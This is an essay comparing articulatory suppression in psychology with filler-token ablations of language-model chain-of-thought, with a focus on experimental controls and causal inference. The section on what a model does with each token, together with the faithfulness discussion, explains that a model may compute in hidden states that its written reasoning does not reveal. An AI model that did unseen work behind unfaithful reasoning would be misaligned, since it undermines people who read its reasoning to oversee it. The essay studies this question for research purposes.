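# Articulatory Suppression and Filler Tokens: Two Tests of Whether Verbal Reasoning Works Through Its Content

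## Inner speech, written reasoning and the reason for removing words

Articulatory suppression is a technique from experimental psychology in which a person repeats a syllable, a word or a well-learned sequence while doing another task. The repetition makes it hard for them to talk silently to themselves, and the experimenter measures how this affects the other task. Filler tokens are a technique from research on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models often answer hard questions better if they first write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought. To find out why, researchers replace that reasoning with text unrelated to the problem, such as dots or counting, and see how this affects the answer.

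Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, had people switch between adding and subtracting down lists of arithmetic problems while repeating "a-b-c". Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a language model algebra word problems, among other questions, and replaced its reasoning with a row of dots. In one problem, 30% of a population own at least one TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must pick the share of the whole population that has at least four. When the model could write, it multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and picked 7.2%. With dots, it had to answer without writing out the multiplication. The filler used with models is sometimes nearly the same as the filler used with people. Sachan, in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, asked models to produce "a b c d e" before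 solving a maths problem.

Both kinds of experiment start from the fact that answers tend to be better after verbal reasoning. On the algebra problems, Lanham and colleagues' model scored 28% without written reasoning and 43% with it. One explanation for the 15-point difference is that the model used what the words said. For example, "24% of 30%" is a step in the solution, and once the model has written it, the next step is easy. The content question is whether the improvement depends on what the words say.

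But a person who talks through a problem also spends longer on it and probably concentrates harder, and a model that writes fifty words also runs its whole network many more times before it answers. The computation question is how much of the improvement the extra time, effort or computation would have produced without the words. The content of the words and these other factors could each explain part of the improvement. Lanham and colleagues cared about this question because it affects anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check it. If the gain came from the extra computation, the model could be doing important work that its text doesn't show.

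This section compares experimental designs from two separate literatures. The comparison doesn't come from an existing publication, and it doesn't assume that a language model has inner speech or anything like it. Both designs use the logic of ablation, which is to remove or replace one part of a system to learn what that part contributed. Baddeley (2012), in *Working Memory*, describes his early experiments with Graham Hitch in nearly those terms. They wanted to study people with damaged short-term memory but had no access to such patients, so they set out to "manufacture" their own by giving student volunteers a second task that tied up the relevant system.

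### Inner speech and the phonological loop

*Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) defines inner speech as the experience of language without audible articulation. This includes silently repeating a phone number and mentally rehearsing an argument with a boss. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that inner speech begins as conversation with other people, passes through a stage in which children talk aloud to themselves while they work, and then turns inward, losing much of its grammar. Fernyhough later proposed that adult inner speech is condensed by default, retaining little of the sound of speech, and that it expands into something like full sentences under stress or difficulty.

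*Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposed views of inner speech. On one, inner speech involves only the early stages of producing speech and stops before articulation. On the other, articulation is an important part of it. Recordings of muscle activity give the second view some support, though not consistently. The disagreement matters for any technique that works by keeping the mouth busy, because if much inner speech never reaches a plan for moving the lips and tongue, repeating a syllable might leave it more or less intact.

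The case for suppression is much firmer for one use of inner speech, holding on to words for a few seconds. Working memory is the system that holds and manipulates information during a task. In Baddeley and Hitch's model, it has a central executive, which directs attention, and two subordinate systems, one for visual and spatial material and one for speech. The speech system, called the phonological loop, has a store, where the trace of a word's sound fades within a second or two, and a rehearsal process, which renews the trace by silently repeating the word.

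Two findings shaped the model of the loop. The first is that people confuse words that sound alike. In an early experiment, Baddeley found that people recalled 80% of five-word sequences correctly when the words sounded different (pit, day, cow) and 10% when they sounded similar (man, mat, can). Similarity of meaning made much less difference, with 71% recalled correctly when the meanings differed and 65% when they were similar. The second finding is that people remember fewer long words than short ones, and can remember roughly as many as they can say in two seconds. We would expect this if silent rehearsal runs at about the speed of speech and has to cover the whole list before the first item fades.

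Now suppose the person has to keep saying "the". Rehearsal uses the processes that plan speech, and a speaker can't easily plan "the" and "hippopotamus" at the same moment. The word "the" is useful because it occupies articulation but is thought to leave most of the person's attention free. The model predicts that if long words are harder only because they take longer to rehearse, blocking rehearsal should make long and short words equally hard. It does, and performance drops overall.

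Under suppression, similar-sounding words are still harder to remember than different-sounding ones if people hear the list, but not if they read it. Baddeley interprets this as evidence that heard speech enters the store automatically, whereas written words enter only when the reader says them silently. Suppression therefore affects readers more than listeners, so experimenters should probably present the main task in writing.

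Blocking rehearsal reduces memory span less than one might guess. Most people can repeat back six or seven digits, and Baddeley puts the loss at about two when the digits are written and the person is suppressing. He compares the loop to the thumb, which is small and not essential but very useful. Some patients with damage to this system could repeat back only two digits, yet one was an efficient secretary and another ran a shop.

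The block is also incomplete. Norris, Butterfield and colleagues (2017), in *Phonological recoding under articulatory suppression*, had people read lists of words under suppression and spot rhymes or words that sound identical. They did well above chance, though they should have failed if suppression kept written words from taking on a sound. They did make more false alarms to pairs such as "give" and "five", which look as if they should rhyme, so suppression had evidently pushed them towards spelling without cutting them off from sound. Some psychologists also doubt that the phonological store exists. *The phonological store of working memory*, a critique from 2024, notes that a sequence of changing pure tones also disrupts memory for a list of words, which is hard to explain if the disruption comes from speech sounds interfering with each other inside a speech store. The critique favours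 explaining verbal short-term memory through perception and the planning of movement. I think this dispute leaves the practical case for suppression mostly intact, especially since the rival account also gives speech planning a central role.

The loop can also carry instructions. In another study that Baddeley describes, people went down a column of digits, alternately adding 1 and subtracting 1. Suppression slowed the alternation almost as much as a far more demanding verbal task did, apparently because people had been cueing themselves with a silent "plus, minus, plus". When the experimenters printed the plus and minus signs on the answer sheet, suppression no longer slowed people down. The printed signs gave the same information as the silent words, so this was an early hint that the content of those words mattered.

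### From Murray to Baddeley and Hitch

Later authors credit the technique to a 1967 paper by the psychologist D. J. Murray. According to Macdonald (1971), Murray and George Sperling had both suggested that people translate what they see or hear into an acoustic form, by speaking it aloud or silently, before it enters short-term memory. Making people say something irrelevant was a way to study that translation. Cowan, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *An adult model of preschool children's speech memory*, report that two early studies found the difference between reading and listening described above, but a third, which used silent articulation, found no significant reduction of the similarity effect for either reading or listening.

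Baddeley and Hitch (1974), in *Working Memory*, applied suppression, which had been used with memory lists, to reasoning. Several theorists had claimed that short-term memory serves as a general workspace for thought, but Hitch et al. (2024) recall in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that nobody seemed to have investigated the claim systematically. Twelve undergraduates judged whether sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" were true of a pair of letters. For the pair AB, the correct answer is "true". Each undergraduate solved 32 of these problems under four conditions. In three of the conditions, they spoke throughout at four to five words a second.

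| What the person said | Mean time (seconds) | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.79 | 8.1% |
| "The" | 3.13 | 10.6% |
| "One" to "six", repeatedly | 3.22 | 5.6% |
| A new random six-digit number, repeatedly | 4.27 | 10.3% |

Saying "the" slowed people's reasoning by 12%, and repeating random digits slowed it by 53%. Both tasks kept the mouth equally busy, so Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the load on memory mattered much more than using the articulators. The slowing from "the" and from counting just missed statistical significance, yet their summary table later in the chapter lists suppression as impairing reasoning. That is a generous reading, although with twelve people a nonsignificant result isn't good evidence of no effect either.

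The following year, Baddeley, Thomson and Buchanan (1975) cited suppression as part of the evidence that memory span relies on a speech code, and it has been a standard tool since. Its effect depends partly on what people repeat. In Cowan and colleagues' experiments, whispering the alphabet cut adults' span for different-sounding words from 5.6 to 4.0, close to the level of young children. Continuously whispering a single letter, in a separate group, cut it from 5.8 to 4.9. Both tasks occupy articulation, but whispering the alphabet also requires keeping track of a sequence. Some of the harm from a suppression task may therefore come from its effort, which raises the computation question in the human experiments.

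### What a language model does with each token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a fixed series of processing stages, called layers. The list that a layer produces for a token is called a hidden state. The model can use it when processing later tokens, but it doesn't appear in the text.

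The hidden state at position i after layer l is h(i, l). The model computes it from the states one layer down at that position and all earlier ones, h(1, l − 1) through h(i, l − 1). Attention is the mechanism that fetches information from the earlier positions. After the last layer, the hidden state at the last position gives a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the layers again at the new position. This process is token feedback, in which each token the model has chosen becomes input to everything it computes afterwards.

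The full stack of layers runs at every position, whatever the token. A model with 80 layers computes 50 × 80 = 4,000 hidden states for a 50-token question before it answers. Adding 100 dots after the question raises the number to 12,000. A dot enters the first layer with no information about TVs or percentages, but the layers at its position can draw on the question. Its hidden state could in principle hold part of the solution, which the model could then use at the answer position.

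Experiments can test whether a model uses this room for extra computation. Lanham and colleagues found no gain from dots, but Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that several newer models do better on maths with filler.

Extra positions also can't provide every kind of computation. Each hidden state depends only on states in lower layers, so in a model with 80 layers, a calculation can pass through at most 80 successive layers between question and answer, however many dots are added. The dots allow more parallel computation, in which steps are carried out side by side, but not more serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* presents this as the main difference between filler and a chain of thought. Once a model has written "0.072", that result becomes input to the first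 layer, and all 80 layers can work on it. With m written tokens before the answer, the longest possible chain grows from 80 layers to 80 × (m + 1). Replacing the reasoning with an equal number of dots keeps the number of hidden states the same but removes both the words and the feedback that provides this extra depth.

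## Which conditions an experiment needs and what their differences measure

People who solve a problem more slowly while repeating "the" may have lost the use of their inner speech, or they may just be busier. To separate these explanations, psychologists usually compare three conditions: the main task alone, with a matched control task, and with verbal interference. Verbal interference is any second task that occupies language, and articulatory suppression is the simplest example. The matched control task is non-verbal, such as tapping a foot, and should be about as demanding as the verbal one.

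Experiments on language models also usually have three conditions: filler, a chain of thought, and a direct answer, in which the model must answer immediately.

| Condition | Verbal content | Time or extra positions | Added load | Token feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, no second task | Inner speech available | Whatever time the person takes | None | Does not apply |
| Person, matched control task | Inner speech available | Whatever time the person takes | Effort of tapping | Does not apply |
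| Person, verbal interference | Inner speech largely blocked | Whatever time the person takes | Effort of repeating | Does not apply |
| Model, direct answer | None | No extra positions | None | None before the answer |
| Model, filler | None about the problem | One position per filler token | Possibly some, if the filler distracts the model or the model must produce it | None if the experimenter inserts the filler; if the model writes a fixed filler, the loop runs but carries no results |
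| Model, chain of thought | Written reasoning | One position per reasoning token | None beyond the writing | Yes |

The human experiments take away inner speech that people already have, whereas the model experiments add written words to a model that would otherwise answer directly. The control conditions therefore reproduce different side effects. Tapping reproduces the effort of the second task used to suppress inner speech, and filler reproduces the extra positions that come with written words.

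Time also has a different role in the two tests. The experimenter decides how many positions the model gets, whereas people working at their own pace take as long as they need, and experimenters often record that time as the result.

For the model comparison to be fair, the filler should be as long as the reasoning it replaces. If the reasoning ran to 200 tokens and the filler to 20, a difference in accuracy could come from the 180 extra positions. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proposes comparing a direct answer with the model's own reasoning, correct reasoning supplied by the experimenter, slightly corrupted reasoning, and irrelevant text of matching length.

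### Selective effect, filler gain and remainder

Let T be the average time people need for the main task. The selective effect is the harm done by verbal interference beyond the harm done by the matched control task:

Selective effect = [T(verbal) − T(quiet)] − [T(tapping) − T(quiet)] = T(verbal) − T(tapping)

In an invented example, people sort a pack of cards by a rule they have to keep in mind. They need 60 seconds when they do nothing else, 64 while tapping and 76 while repeating a word. Tapping adds 4 seconds and repeating a word adds 16, so the selective effect is 12 seconds. If the experimenter measured accuracy instead, the selective effect would be accuracy while tapping minus accuracy while repeating a word, so that a positive number still meant harm.

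The quiet condition cancels out of the formula, but the experiment still needs it to show whether tapping slows people down. If people also took 60 seconds while tapping, tapping might have been too easy to match the effort of repeating a word. The selective effect would then include some of the slowdown from that effort.

For models, let A be accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. Two differences matter:

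Filler gain = A(filler) − A(direct)

Remainder = A(chain of thought) − A(filler)

In a second invented example, a model gets 40% of problems right with a direct answer, 48% with filler and 88% with a chain of thought. The whole benefit of reasoning is 48 percentage points. The filler gain is 8 points, one sixth of that benefit, and the remainder is 40 points.

The remaining 40 points don't measure the effect of content alone, because the table lists two things that a chain of thought has and filler lacks, the words and token feedback. The 8-point filler gain doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation either. Extra positions might have raised accuracy by 12 points while the strangeness of the filler lowered it by 4. An average can also hide changes in both directions. On 100 problems, a gain of 8 could mean that the model solved 12 new ones and failed 4 that it had solved before, so it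 is worth comparing the conditions problem by problem.

Boman defines a system's sensitivity to an intervention as its average error without the intervention minus its average error with it. This formula covers the filler gain. In the invented example, the error falls from 60% to 52%, the same 8 points. Because models often pick their tokens partly at random, the experimenter has to average over repeated samples or control the random seeds. Boman also warns that a positive result doesn't identify a unique cause, since changing one stage changes everything downstream of it.

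### The difference of differences

The 12-second selective effect might instead arise because repeating a word is harder than tapping, and the experimenter matched them badly. One way to check is to repeat the experiment with a version of the main task that no longer needs words, such as card sorting with the rule printed on the page. Suppose people now need 60 seconds with no second task, 64 while tapping and 65 while repeating a word (these numbers are also invented).

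| | No second task | Tapping | Repeating a word | Selective effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule kept in mind | 60 s | 64 s | 76 s | 12 s |
| Rule printed on the page | 60 s | 64 s | 65 s | 1 s |

The difference of differences is 12 − 1 = 11 seconds. If repeating a word were just more tiring than tapping, it should still add about 12 seconds more than tapping does when the rule is on the page. It adds only 1 second more, so most of the harm seems to come from losing the words used to remember the rule. The study with printed plus and minus signs that Baddeley described used the same reasoning.

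The tapping column shows that tapping still adds 4 seconds when the rule is printed. This is evidence against the objection that printing the rule made the whole task easier and left people with attention to spare for the repetition. Spare attention should have reduced the delay from tapping too.

Real data will rarely be this neat, because a printed rule will probably speed people up even when they have no second task. The result can then depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a second task slows people by 10% whatever they are doing. It adds 6 seconds to a task that takes 60 and 3 seconds to a task that takes 30. The slowdowns differ by 3 seconds, although words played no part in either. On a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, the difference disappears. Henson, in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, calls this kind of problem "the curse of nonlinearity". It affects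 models as well. In log-odds, a common alternative to percentages, the filler gain in the invented example is about 14% of the total benefit instead of 17%. The change is small here but would be larger for accuracies close to 0% or 100%.

Showing that an effect has vanished is also hard. The psychologist Saul Sternberg, in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (2003), points out that a nonsignificant test may only mean that the data were noisy. He describes an experiment with six people in which one effect averaged only 2.5 milliseconds, but the 95% confidence interval reached 15. An experimenter who prints the rule should therefore report how large a selective effect the data still allow. They should also test the 11 seconds directly, because a significant effect in one version of the task and a nonsignificant effect in the other could easily differ by chance.

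A similar check for models would use questions on which written steps shouldn't help, such as those that depend on a fact the model doesn't know and can't work out. The remainder should then be close to zero. Easy questions would be a poor choice because if the model already gets 97% right with filler, the remainder can't exceed 3 points, whatever the reasoning contributes.

### Subtraction and pure insertion

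All of these quantities come from subtraction, a method that the Dutch ophthalmologist Franciscus Donders applied to thinking in 1868. In an example from W. W. Norton's *The Psychological Story*, a person reacts as fast as possible to a light, and then to a light of a particular colour. Donders took the extra time in the colour task to be the time needed to identify a colour. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) quotes his idea to "interpose" new mental components into a process and see how much longer it took. It also quotes his doubts about the method, which he compared to entering a room from two different sides to do something there. He thought it unlikely that a person would leave by a third door after the same interval both times.

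Sternberg sets out what the method takes for granted. Call the two processes α and β. The experimenter assumes that the simpler task uses α alone, that the harder task uses α and β, and that their contributions to the measurement add up. If u(α) and u(β) are those contributions and M is the measurement, then:

M(simple) = u(α)

M(hard) = u(α) + u(β)

M(hard) − M(simple) = u(β)

The subtraction produces a value for u(β) whether or not the assumptions are true, so the value can't be evidence for them.

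The central assumption, which psychologists call pure insertion, is that adding or removing one process leaves the others unchanged. It could plausibly fail in both kinds of experiment. A person who can't talk silently might start picturing the rule. A model that writes its reasoning might use each position mainly to choose the next word, and so do less hidden work than it does over filler. In that case, the 88% wouldn't include the 8-point filler gain, and subtracting it would understate what the reasoning contributed.

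Brain imaging researchers adopted subtraction in the 1980s. They scanned people during two tasks and attributed the difference in activity to the process that only one task required. Karl Friston and colleagues criticised this method in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). They studied people recognising objects and retrieving the objects' names. Retrieving names didn't by itself activate the inferotemporal region, which is involved in recognising objects, but it strongly changed how the region responded during recognition. A researcher who looked only for activity added by name retrieval would have missed this region's part in naming. In *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price call the belief that the extra activity belonged to the added process their "first misconception".

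Friston and colleagues recommended factorial designs, which vary two factors and include every combination. If each factor is a process that can be present or absent, the design has four conditions, and an experimenter can test whether the effect of one process depends on the other. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction, and the difference of differences above is a way to measure it.

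The three human conditions almost form a factorial design, with load as one factor and blocked inner speech as the other. But one combination is missing. No condition blocks inner speech without giving the person something extra to do. Suppose the load costs a seconds, losing the words costs w, and having both problems at once costs a further i. Then:

T(tapping) = T(quiet) + a

T(verbal) = T(quiet) + a + w + i

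Selective effect = w + i

The invented 12 seconds could therefore be w = 12 and i = 0, or w = 5 and i = 7. The model conditions also lack one combination, written reasoning that takes up no extra positions, which is impossible because each token needs one. The remainder therefore includes any benefit that arises only when words and extra positions occur together. The printed-rule experiment has all four combinations of second task (tapping or repeating) and rule (remembered or printed). It can test whether the harm depends on needing words, but it can't separate w from i.

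In Sternberg's own alternative, from *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), the experimenter makes two parts of a task easier or harder, without adding or removing whole processes, and checks whether the effects add. In one experiment that Sternberg describes, people saw a digit telling them which hand to respond with. Degrading the digit slowed them by 34 milliseconds, and making the response more complex slowed them by 25. The interaction was only 2 ± 5 milliseconds, which suggests that reading the digit and starting the response are separate stages. To apply the method to inner speech, an experimenter might vary how many rules people have to remember or how fast they must repeat the word.

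Even additive response times don't guarantee pure insertion. *The Impact of Inserting an Additional Mental Process* (2018) reports an experiment in which each trial required people to replace a letter with a number from memory, multiply two numbers, do both, or do neither. Response times and averaged recordings of electrical brain activity showed no sign of a violation. But when the researchers analysed the recordings trial by trial, they found that adding either process had changed the duration of other stages. Most experiments on suppression or filler record only answers and times, so they could miss such changes.

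The assumption has some support from research closely related to suppression. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* describes a patient, J.B., with a selective deficit in short-term memory for speech, and concludes that subtraction works for at least this kind of memory. It adds that operations involving meaning or executive control may be different. That would make subtraction safer for experiments on holding a list of words than for experiments on switching between rules.

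Removing a component that a system normally uses can also do no harm. In an example from Friston and Price, two patients who each had damage to only one of two brain pathways could still read, but a patient with damage to both had trouble, so either pathway was evidently enough. Someone with a good visual strategy might likewise show almost no selective effect, even if they talk themselves through the task whenever they can. A small selective effect is therefore better evidence that people can manage without inner speech than that they don't use it.

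### Interventions that change more than one thing

Philosophers of science have tried to specify which manipulations reveal a cause. Experiments need manipulation because two things can be correlated without one causing the other. A barometer reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause one. Similarly, a model may write its longest reasoning on the hardest problems, so long reasoning could correlate with wrong answers even if it helps.

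Manipulating something isn't sufficient, however. If a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because they expect to, the doctor has manipulated the drug and recovery has followed, although the drug did nothing. The philosopher James Woodward therefore requires an intervention to be "surgical", meaning that any change in the outcome comes about only through the thing the experimenter set out to change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, he states four conditions for an intervention I on a variable X, when the question is whether X causes Y:

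1. I is the only cause of X, so the usual influences on X no longer matter.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X also causes I.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y.

In a suppression experiment, I is the instruction to repeat a word, X is inner speech and Y is the time people take. The useless drug violates condition 2, because taking a pill affects recovery through the patient's expectations. Always running the suppression trials last would violate condition 3, because how late a trial came in the session would determine whether people were told to repeat a word and would also affect their times through practice or fatigue. Randomising the order prevents this.

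Woodward's approach also defines a causal effect as the difference between the outcome when an intervention sets X to one value and the outcome when it sets X to another, in given background circumstances. The selective effect and the filler gain are attempts to estimate such differences. The background matters because the effect of one cause can depend on the others. For example, a filler gain of 8 points on arithmetic, measured on one model with one prompt, might differ with another model, prompt or set of problems.

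An intervention is fat-handed if it changes several variables at once, like a thick finger pressing two piano keys. Repeating a word takes up attention as well as inner speech, and replacing reasoning with dots removes token feedback as well as words. *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (Eronen, 2018) argues that fat-handed interventions are probably the norm in psychology. It also argues that psychological interventions are likely to be "soft", meaning they influence their target without fully controlling it, which violates condition 1. Eronen thinks researchers currently lack the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from interventions with both faults.

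He also objects that researchers can realistically hold other factors constant only for groups, by averaging over many people, and a result for a group needn't hold for its members. The invented selective effect of 12 seconds could come from everyone losing 12 seconds, or from half the people losing 24 and the rest losing nothing. These would be quite different findings about inner speech. Measuring each person repeatedly would help distinguish them, though practice might change how people do the task.

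Measurement is also difficult, because an experimenter can't observe how much inner speech the repetition has blocked. In later work, Eronen argues that psychology's causal complexity and ambiguous concepts create fundamental obstacles to measuring psychological variables.

The ambiguity would be a problem even if the intervention were perfectly controlled. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* illustrates this with total cholesterol, which combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which raises the risk of it. A researcher can produce the same total with different amounts of each, and these affect the heart differently, so "the effect of total cholesterol" has no single value. "Inner speech" may be a similar mixture, since it covers rehearsing a list, recalling a rule and encouraging oneself. "Written reasoning" may be one too, since it can include restating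 the question, calculating and checking. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by naming the particular use of words under test, as in the card-sorting example.

Other philosophers are less pessimistic about interventions on the mind. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, argues that psychology explains behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered a person's psychological state, and draws examples from research on perception. He is defending an account of what psychological explanations mean, so Eronen could accept it and still doubt that experimenters can carry out the interventions. Another option is to relax the requirements for an intervention. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, discusses John Campbell's claim that the interventionist account must be amended before it can apply to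 psychology, because of what a surgical intervention on a mental state would involve.

The most practical reply to Eronen is to use more than one intervention. Tapping shares the unwanted effects of suppression, so subtracting the impairment it causes removes those effects to the extent that the two tasks match and their effects add. Printing the rule acts on the same thing as suppression, the need to hold the rule in words, but it puts no load on the person and doesn't involve the mouth. If printing the rule removes the harm that suppression causes, anyone who attributes that harm to effort alone has to account for both results.

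## How to block inner speech and match the effort

To block inner speech, an experimenter has to decide what people will repeat, whether they will say it aloud, how fast they will repeat it, and how to check that they keep going. Each decision affects how much inner speech the repetition blocks and how much effort it takes.

Researchers have made these decisions very differently. De Livio and colleagues reviewed 147 studies, most from the past decade, and found that few experimenters justified their choice of words or syllables by predicting its effect on the main task. Several didn't report what language people repeated these in, or whether it was their native language. Experimenters gave especially little detail when suppression was only a precaution, as in visual memory experiments that use it to stop people naming what they see.

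### What people say, and how fast

The repeated items in these studies include "la", "the", "December", "California", the number 753 and the invented word "babataka". These items make different demands on the speaker. Speakers seem to store common syllables as ready-made motor programs, so repeating "the" soon becomes nearly automatic, whereas they have to assemble a long or unfamiliar word from its parts. They have to remember a number like 753 as well as pronounce it, and a word like "Monday" may bring its meaning to mind. Longer items might block inner speech more thoroughly, but De Livio and colleagues found no study comparing long and short items for this purpose. A short, familiar syllable is probably the best default, since the effort of repeating it is the easiest to match.

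People can say the syllable aloud, whisper it, mouth it or repeat it only in their heads. If they say it aloud, they also hear their own voice, which distracts them in a way that foot tapping doesn't. Silent repetition removes this distraction, but the experimenter can't verify that people are doing it properly. Speaking aloud seems safer, because someone who stops repeating the syllable silently will do well on the main task and look like someone who never needed inner speech.

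De Livio and colleagues found no standard pace for saying the words. If a short word takes a quarter of a second to say, a speaker who says one every 750 milliseconds has half a second free between words, enough for a silent "minus". At the four to five words a second that Baddeley and Hitch required, there is almost no gap, but keeping up is harder. Some experimenters let people choose their own pace, which allows them to slow down whenever the main task becomes difficult.

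A metronome keeps the pace steady but adds noise, so Gaillard, Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2012), in *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge*, played one in every condition. Their 57 students learned a repeating sequence of screen positions by pressing the matching keys. They were then asked first to reproduce the sequence, then to produce one as different from it as possible. One group said "ba-ba-ba" in time with a beat every 750 milliseconds, another tapped a foot on each beat, and a third only heard the metronome. The experimenter demonstrated the speaking or tapping, let people practise, and reminded them to keep up when they fell behind. Articulatory suppression specifically impaired people's ability to avoid the learned sequence.

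### Heavier kinds of verbal interference

Articulatory suppression occupies only part of the language system. Experimenters who want to occupy more of it have three main alternatives. They can give people a verbal memory load, such as a list of digits to remember until the end of the trial. They can ask people to shadow continuous speech, repeating it aloud with as little delay as possible. Or they can have people make judgments about words, such as whether two rhyme.

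| Second task | Language it occupies | General attention it takes | Possible control task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating a syllable | Planning and producing speech sounds | Little, once practised | Tapping a foot at the same pace |
| Remembering digits or syllables | Storing and rehearsing speech sounds | More as the list grows | Remembering a visual pattern |
| Shadowing speech | Hearing, recognising and producing words and sentences | A lot, without a break | Copying a rhythm by tapping |
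| Judging words | Sound, spelling or meaning, depending on the question | A lot, because each item needs a decision | Judging shapes or tones |

Tasks that occupy more language tend to demand more attention, as happened when Baddeley and Hitch replaced "the" with random digits. A heavier task is less likely to leave a form of inner speech unblocked, but it needs a more demanding control task, and demanding tasks are harder to match. Word judgments also require people to give two sets of answers, which can interfere with each other. Memory loads have the practical advantage that the experimenter can check whether the person kept the digits in mind by asking for them at the end.

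Experimenters can also check whether a second task disrupts verbal rehearsal or just uses up attention. In *Phonological similarity effect in complex span task*, people tried to remember lists of words while doing another task, which varied in how much attention it took and whether it involved speaking. They recalled fewer words when the other task took more attention or involved speaking, but only speaking removed the usual disadvantage for words that sound alike. A suppression study could include a similar short memory test with written words. If similar-sounding words are still harder to remember than different-sounding ones, the repetition probably hasn't blocked much rehearsal.

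### Emerson and Miyake's arithmetic lists

On some of Emerson and Miyake's lists, people used only one operation, and on others they alternated between adding and subtracting. Alternating takes longer, and the extra time is the switch cost:

Switch cost = T(alternating list) − T(single-operation lists)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with no second task need 50 seconds for a single-operation list and 60 for an alternating one. They need 52 and 62 seconds while tapping a foot, and 53 and 71 while repeating "a-b-c". The switch costs (alternating minus single-operation time) are 10, 10 and 18 seconds, so the selective effect of repetition on switching is 18 − 10 = 8 seconds. Repetition also adds 3 seconds to the single-operation list, but the subtraction removes any slowing that affects both kinds of list equally.

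Emerson and Miyake found that suppression greatly increased the switch cost. Kray, Gaspard and colleagues (2013), in *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations*, cite this study among those in which tapping produced no such increase. The difference could mean that people remind themselves in words which operation comes next, or that tapping took too little attention to be a fair match.

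The other three experiments help to separate these explanations. In each, Emerson and Miyake varied one feature of the main task: the cues for what to do next, the difficulty of the tasks, or the number of tasks people switched between. Only the cues affected how much harm suppression did. Kray and colleagues, summarising this and related studies, report that suppression does most harm when there are no cues or when the cues are abstract. People can read a printed plus sign directly as "add", but they have to translate a colour into "add" first, and they may do this in words.

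If suppression worked by draining attention, one might expect it to do more harm when the tasks were harder. Emerson and Miyake didn't find this, but that is only moderate evidence against the attention explanation, because harder arithmetic slows both kinds of list and calculating the switch cost subtracts most of that slowing. The result for cues is stronger evidence, because the cues changed the need for a verbal reminder. However, printed signs could also make alternation easier in general, as in the card-sorting example above.

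The term "switch cost" may also be misleading, because people working through an alternating list have to keep track of which operation is due as well as switch between operations. Kray and colleagues separate these demands with two measures. The mixing cost is the difference in performance between a block with two tasks and a block with one. The switching cost is the difference, within a two-task block, between trials where the task changes and trials where it repeats. Most of the studies they cite, including Emerson and Miyake's, found that suppression increased mixing costs but not switching costs in this narrower sense. So inner speech may help people keep track of their place in the sequence more than it helps them switch.

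A more direct way to test whether two secondary tasks demand equal effort is to see whether they equally disrupt a third task that needs no words. *Eye-tracking control experiment*, an appendix to a thesis, had 24 students search for a letter T among Ls while either tapping a finger or silently mouthing, to check that the two made similar demands before using them in the main experiment. The weak point of this approach is the choice of third task, which mattered a great deal in research on how people reason about beliefs.

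### How a poor match can produce a finding

A false-belief task tests whether someone understands that another person can be wrong about the world. *Thinking While Talking* (Newton and de Villiers, 2007) tested whether adults need language for this. In its videos, a costumed character hid some food and a cat moved it. In the false-belief version, the character was away when the cat moved the food, so it should look where it had hidden it. In the true-belief version, it saw the move. People chose between two endings while they either shadowed recorded speech or tapped along to copy a rhythm.

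| | Correct while shadowing speech | Correct while tapping | Selective effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | 13 of 31 (42%) | 29 of 35 (83%) | 41 points |
| True belief | 32 of 35 (91%) | 31 of 31 (100%) | 9 points |

This looks like strong evidence. Shadowing did far more harm than tapping, mostly on false beliefs, where the gap between the two tasks was 32 points larger than on true beliefs. Newton and de Villiers had also run a pilot to check whether the two tasks were equally demanding. People searched displays of faces while shadowing or tapping, and the two tasks didn't differ significantly in their effect on speed or errors.

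Dungan and Saxe (2012), in *Matched False-Belief Performance During Verbal and Nonverbal Interference*, thought the pilot had used the wrong third task. Searching for faces needs little spatial memory, but the false-belief videos require people to follow an object from place to place. Shadowing speech and tapping a rhythm could disturb a face search equally but disturb that tracking by different amounts. People also shadowed speech continuously but tapped in short turns, listening to a bar of rhythm and then copying it. Newton and de Villiers had first tried continuous tapping, but people could not learn it.

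Dungan and Saxe repeated the experiment with two rhythms. At 125 beats per minute, people did about as well as they did with no second task. At 150 beats per minute they did worse, and no differently from people shadowing speech. An experimenter who had used only the slower rhythm might well have concluded that language was essential, but the difference supporting that conclusion disappeared at the slightly faster rhythm.

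The true-belief videos couldn't rule out effort as the explanation because they were easier than the false-belief videos. With no second task, everyone in Dungan and Saxe's first experiment got the true-belief video right (16 of 16), but only 12 of 16 got the false-belief video right. People could therefore lose some attention and still pass the true-belief video. Comparing the drops in score on two tasks rules out effort only if extra effort would also have lowered scores on the comparison task, and scores close to 100% can hide that effect.

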